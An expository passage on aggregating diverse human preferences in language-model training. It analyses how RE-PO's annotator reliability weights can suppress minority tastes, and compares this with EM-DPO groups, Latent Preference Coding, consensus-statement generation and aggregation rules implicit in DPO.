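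RE-PO could handle such pairs if the model kept rating both answers about equally likely to be preferred, because dissenting labels would then keep a high w. But the reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained clearly favored one answer. One of them, trained on combined labels to predict HelpSteer2's five-point ratings, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on pairs where annotators agreed and 1.34 points apart where they had strong preferences in opposite directions. The gap was 0.86 on pairs that most annotators called a tie.

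Small score gaps also failed to identify disputed pairs. The ordinary reward models had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, even when trained on every annotator's label. DPO also gives each answer a single implicit score, so its margins may have the same weakness. If so, RE-PO would give dissenters a low w on the pairs where dissent is most reasonable.

Zhang and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each answer and flags pairs whose means are close relative to their spread. On MultiPref, it detected disagreement with an AUROC of 0.615 and predicted individual choices about as accurately as the best ordinary model (66.4% against 66.3%). Detection is still weak, but the result shows that the text of a pair holds some information about whether people will disagree.

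The benchmarks don't penalise a model for taking the majority's side. A language-model judge using Arena-Hard's instructions declared a winner on 73.8% of MultiPref's disputed pairs and 73.1% of its agreed ones. When one answer complied with a contested request and the other refused, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. On WildBench, which is also scored by a language model, Zhang and colleagues found six unclear prompts where one model had asked for clarification, and that model lost on five of them.

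### From 60 percent to 75 percent

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer bulleted answers, 40% prefer plain paragraphs, and nobody makes a mistake. If a developer fixes η, the assumed probability that a label is correct, at 0.7, RE-PO's formula requires 0.6 = 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), where p is the inferred probability that bulleted answers are preferred. This gives p = 0.75, which overstates the actual 60% majority.

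The table shows how the result depends on η. The last column gives the fully trained model's odds of writing bullets rather than paragraphs, assuming β = 0.1 and a frozen copy that assigns both equal probability.

| Fixed reliability η | Inferred preference for bullets | Margin | Odds of bullets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (plain DPO) | 0.60 | 0.41 | 58 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.625 | 0.51 | 165 to 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 59,000 to 1 |
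| 0.6 | 1.00 | unbounded | unbounded |

When 60% of annotators prefer bullets, plain DPO already pushes the model toward using them 98% of the time. The margin is β times the change in the log-odds, so DPO raises the annotators' odds of 1.5 to the power 1/β. That exponent is 10 here, and 100 at the β of 0.01 that Cao and colleagues used. A single epoch stops well short of this limit. Even so, DPO itself causes most of the drop in the minority's share, and RE-PO adds to it. A developer who wants 40% of answers in paragraphs would need a different objective or a model that adapts to the user.

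### How a taste for short answers costs votes on facts

RE-PO gives each annotator a single reliability η for all subjects, so an annotator's disagreements about style also affect how it treats their labels on facts. Suppose 70% of an annotator's pairs are factual and 30% are about style. The annotator is always right on the factual pairs but always prefers the shorter answer on the style pairs, where the majority prefers the longer one. If the model's probabilities stay fixed at 0.9 for the correct answer on factual pairs and 0.9 for the longer answer on style pairs, RE-PO's updates converge to a reliability of 0.75 for this annotator, even though they made no errors.

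Now the annotator corrects the model on a fact, choosing an answer that the model gives a probability of only 0.1. At η = 0.75, w is 0.25 and the push towards the right answer is 0.15. An equally knowledgeable colleague who shares the majority's taste might have an η of 0.99, and the push from the same label would be 0.82. If style decided half of the pairs, the first annotator's η would fall to 0.5 and their labels would have no effect. If it decided more than half, RE-PO would train the model against their labels, including the correct ones about facts.

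The effect is probably milder in MultiPref. Annotators diverged on 39% of its pairs, and length was a factor in 38% of those, or about 15% of all pairs. An annotator in the minority on exactly these pairs would get an η of 0.94 and a push of 0.53 on the factual correction. Estimating a separate η for each kind of question would prevent the spillover, but each estimate would use fewer labels.

### Inferring groups of annotators

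EM can also look for groups of people in place of errors. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, propose EM-DPO, which assumes that each annotator belongs to one of K hidden groups and trains a copy of the language model for each group. The E-step computes the probability that annotator i belongs to group k:

γ_ik ∝ f_k × ∏_j P_k(label j of annotator i).

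Here f_k is group k's share of all annotators, P_k is the probability that group k's model gives to a label, and the product is over all of annotator i's labels. In the M-step, f_k becomes the average of γ_ik over annotators. Each group's model then trains on all the labels with the DPO loss, with annotator i's labels weighted by γ_ik.

Suppose two groups are the same size, and the first group's model gives each of an annotator's labels a probability of 0.7 while the second's gives 0.4. After one label, the probability that the annotator belongs to the first group is 64%, and after five such labels it is 94%. The person who likes short answers would join others with the same taste, and that person's labels would keep full weight in that group on every subject. RE-PO's likelihood is the special case in which the second model always prefers the opposite of the first and group membership is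 drawn again for each label.

EM-DPO has no separate category for careless annotators, so someone who clicks at random still ends up in one of the groups. It also produces a model for each group rather than one for everyone. To get a single model, Chidambaram and colleagues compute each group's regret, which is how much less reward the group gets from the common model than from its own. They train the common model for a few batches, increase the weight of the groups with the most regret, and repeat.

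They tested this on simulated annotators based on opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 1,500 users answering 32 questions each. The largest regret of any group was 1.73 for the common model and 3.18 for plain DPO. These regrets are calculated from the group models' own implicit rewards, so they are only as reliable as the inferred groups. Giving each country the best-matching group model raised average accuracy at predicting its choices only from 73.0% to 73.5%. Accuracy rose most for Britain, the smallest group, from 68.1% to 71.0%.

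To distinguish opposing preferences from indifference, the method needs either several labels per person or a different kind of question. Suppose half of all people like long answers and the other half like short ones equally strongly. Every comparison of two answers then splits evenly, as it would if nobody cared about length. With only one such label per person, these two cases can't be told apart, however many people are asked.

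Asking people to choose among three answers can distinguish opposing tastes from indifference. Suppose half the annotators prefer long answers and give a long, a medium and a short answer scores of 2, 0 and −2, while the other half prefer short answers and give the reverse. The long and short answers would then each get 44% of choices and the medium one 12%, while indifferent people would choose each a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues apply an econometric theorem showing that three-way choices identify the whole distribution of tastes if scores are a weighted sum of known features and the answers vary enough.

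They tested this with three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites, and one label per user. With three-way choices, EM-DPO predicted the choices of both opposites with 58.4% accuracy. With two-way choices, its accuracy was 51.5% for one and 55.0% for the other. Models trained on the true groups reached 76.0% and 77.3%, so in practice EM recovered only a small part of what the theorem allows.

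### Preferences that vary with the prompt

What people want also depends on what they ask. *Latent Preference Coding* (Gong, Guan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "how can I kill a Python process", which calls for much less attention to safety than the same question about a person. Its method, LPC, learns a set of vectors, each meant to represent one factor behind preferences. Given the prompt, both answers and which answer won, a small network infers how much weight each factor had. A second network learns to predict these weights from the prompt alone. LPC adds the weighted sum of the vectors to the language model's internal state just before the model predicts each word. Training gradually shifts from the first network's weights to the second's, because only the prompt is available when the finished model is used.

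LPC raised the average score on four tests of reasoning and truthfulness by 0.2 to 3.0 points in all nine combinations of model and training method. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose from 15.0% to 15.3% with DPO, from 14.4% to 15.0% with IPO, and from 12.8% to 15.6% with SimPO.

Gong and colleagues also present LPC as robust to noisy labels. When they flipped some of the training labels, LPC beat plain DPO at every flip rate. But they had added a marker to the prompt of every flipped pair, so the second network could learn from it that the preference was reversed. Real misclicks have no such marker, so the experiment shows only that LPC can separate opposing preferences when something in the prompt identifies them.

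LPC doesn't handle disagreement between people, a problem Gong and colleagues leave to future work. It gives two users who send the same prompt the same mixture of factors, however different their tastes are.

### A consensus that people can reject

Michiel Bakker, a co-author of RE-PO, had earlier worked on a very different way of finding a consensus. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues asked groups of four or five people in Britain to write their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A 70-billion-parameter language model used these opinions to draft 16 statements that the group might accept. A reward model used each person's opinion to predict how much they would agree with each draft, and the system chose the draft with the best predicted result for the group. The participants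 then rated the chosen statement.

Choosing a draft for a group requires a rule for combining individual scores. Bakker and colleagues used a family of rules from welfare economics:

W = ( average of u^(1−τ) )^(1/(1−τ)).

Here u is one person's predicted agreement and τ measures aversion to inequality. At τ = 0, W is the plain average, and as τ grows it approaches the score of the least satisfied person. Suppose three people would give one draft 7, 7 and 1 and another 5, 5 and 4. The first draft ranks higher at τ = 0, with an average of 5 against 4.67, but the second ranks higher once τ is large enough, because its lowest score is 4 rather than 1.

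In the main tests, which used the average, participants preferred the system's best statement to the best opinion from another group member 65% of the time. On 41% of the questions that had divided a group, one of the statements won at least mild agreement from every member. The statements also depended on whose opinions the system used. When it left out a member's opinion without telling them, that person's agreement was 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale, although their rating of the statement's quality hardly changed. Changing τ did not reliably affect the average rating or the lowest one.

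This consensus is a new text that people can read and reject, whereas RE-PO's consensus is a judgment about which of two existing answers is better, and nobody asks the annotators whether they accept it. In the necklace example, where the answers had 356 and 53 words, an answer of 120 words might have satisfied both groups, but no label on the original pair could show that. The procedure is laborious, though, because it needs each group's opinions on each question, and Bakker and colleagues warn that a statement can falsely suggest that a minority agreed.

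Participants also rated every statement twice. Bakker and colleagues used these repeated ratings to measure each person's consistency, and removed inconsistent raters from the reward model's training data. RE-PO instead judges raters' reliability by whether they agree with the model.

### The rule hidden in standard training

Ordinary preference training has an aggregation rule too, although developers rarely choose it deliberately. Suppose seven of ten people prefer A to B by a score difference of 1, and three prefer B by a difference of 4. If each person follows the Bradley–Terry model, the seven choose A 73% of the time and the three choose B 98% of the time. A gets 51.7% of the labels, so DPO learns to prefer it, even though B's average score is higher by 0.5. This happens because a preference four times as strong moves a person's choice rate only about twice as far from 50%.

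*The Sign Estimator*, presented at ICML in 2026, describes the same problem: standard training can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang point out that it is therefore unclear whether RLHF and DPO satisfy diverse users even on average. Their measure, distortion, compares the average satisfaction that the best possible model could achieve with the average that a training method achieves in the worst case. Like Bakker and colleagues' rules, this comparison relies on the strong assumption that scores mean the same thing for different people.

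Anonymous labels cannot correct the problem, because ten people who all very slightly prefer A would also give it 51.7% of the labels, and for them A is the right choice. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) concludes that training one model for the average reward requires some information about annotators, and that even knowing which two labels came from the same person helps. In the example, two votes by the same person on the same pair of responses would agree 71% of the time in the divided group and 50% in the nearly indifferent one.

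*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that, even with full feedback from every type of user, no loss applied directly to the labels both reaches the best model and uses data efficiently. It suggests learning individual rewards and then combining them, as Bakker and colleagues did. It also criticises EM-DPO for its complexity and lack of guarantees.

### Telling error from difference

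RE-PO could use annotators' identities to learn what each of them wants, but it only uses them to estimate how often they are right. Asking the same annotator again, asking for reasons, and looking for patterns across topics would help show whether the labels it treats as unreliable are errors. The table lists what the first and third of these checks should show.

| Reason for the dissenting label | The same person, asked again | Pattern across pairs |
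|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually switches | None |
| Close call | Switches about half the time | Answers of similar quality |
| Missing knowledge | Repeats the choice | One subject, such as mathematics |
| Different taste | Repeats the choice | One feature, such as length, in many subjects |

For the first test, a developer could take just 200 labels with a low w and, some weeks later, ask the people who gave them to judge the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. At a reliability of 0.9, about nine in ten labels would change if most were slips on clear-cut pairs, but few would change if most came from settled tastes. Repeats can't distinguish taste from ignorance, because a person who doesn't know the right answer may choose the same wrong one again.

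Annotators' stated reasons can help distinguish differences in taste from disagreements about facts. "It's shorter" expresses a taste, while "the formula is correct" is a claim that somebody can check. MultiPref includes annotators' reasons, so researchers could already compare the reasons given by more and less reliable annotators. But reasons are weaker evidence than they appear, since Wu's participants readily justified choices they had never made. It may be more informative to ask separate questions about correctness and style before asking for an overall verdict. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats the design of such questions, the instructions and the choice of which answers to show as parts of "ballot design".

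Existing labels can show whether an annotator disagrees with the majority more on some topics than on others. Zhang and colleagues count 189 annotators in MultiPref, with an average of 225 labels each. That is perhaps enough for each annotator to have labeled 60 pairs that differ mainly in style and 60 that differ in correctness. If an annotator sided with the majority on 90% of the factual pairs and 60% of the style pairs, the difference would be about four times its standard error, but a single η for that annotator would hide it.

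Comparing the annotators to whom RE-PO assigns a low reliability η with one another could also show whether they are careless or share a minority taste. Two careless people with an η of 0.6 should agree on only 52% of clear-cut pairs, and each should agree more often, about 59% of the time, with a careful colleague whose η is 0.95. People who share a minority taste should instead agree with each other more than with the majority. Any two of MultiPref's 189 annotators labelled only three or four of the same pairs on average, but if pairs had been assigned at random, 30 annotators with a low η would provide about 1,500 such comparisons in total. Their rate of agreement would then have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish the two cases.
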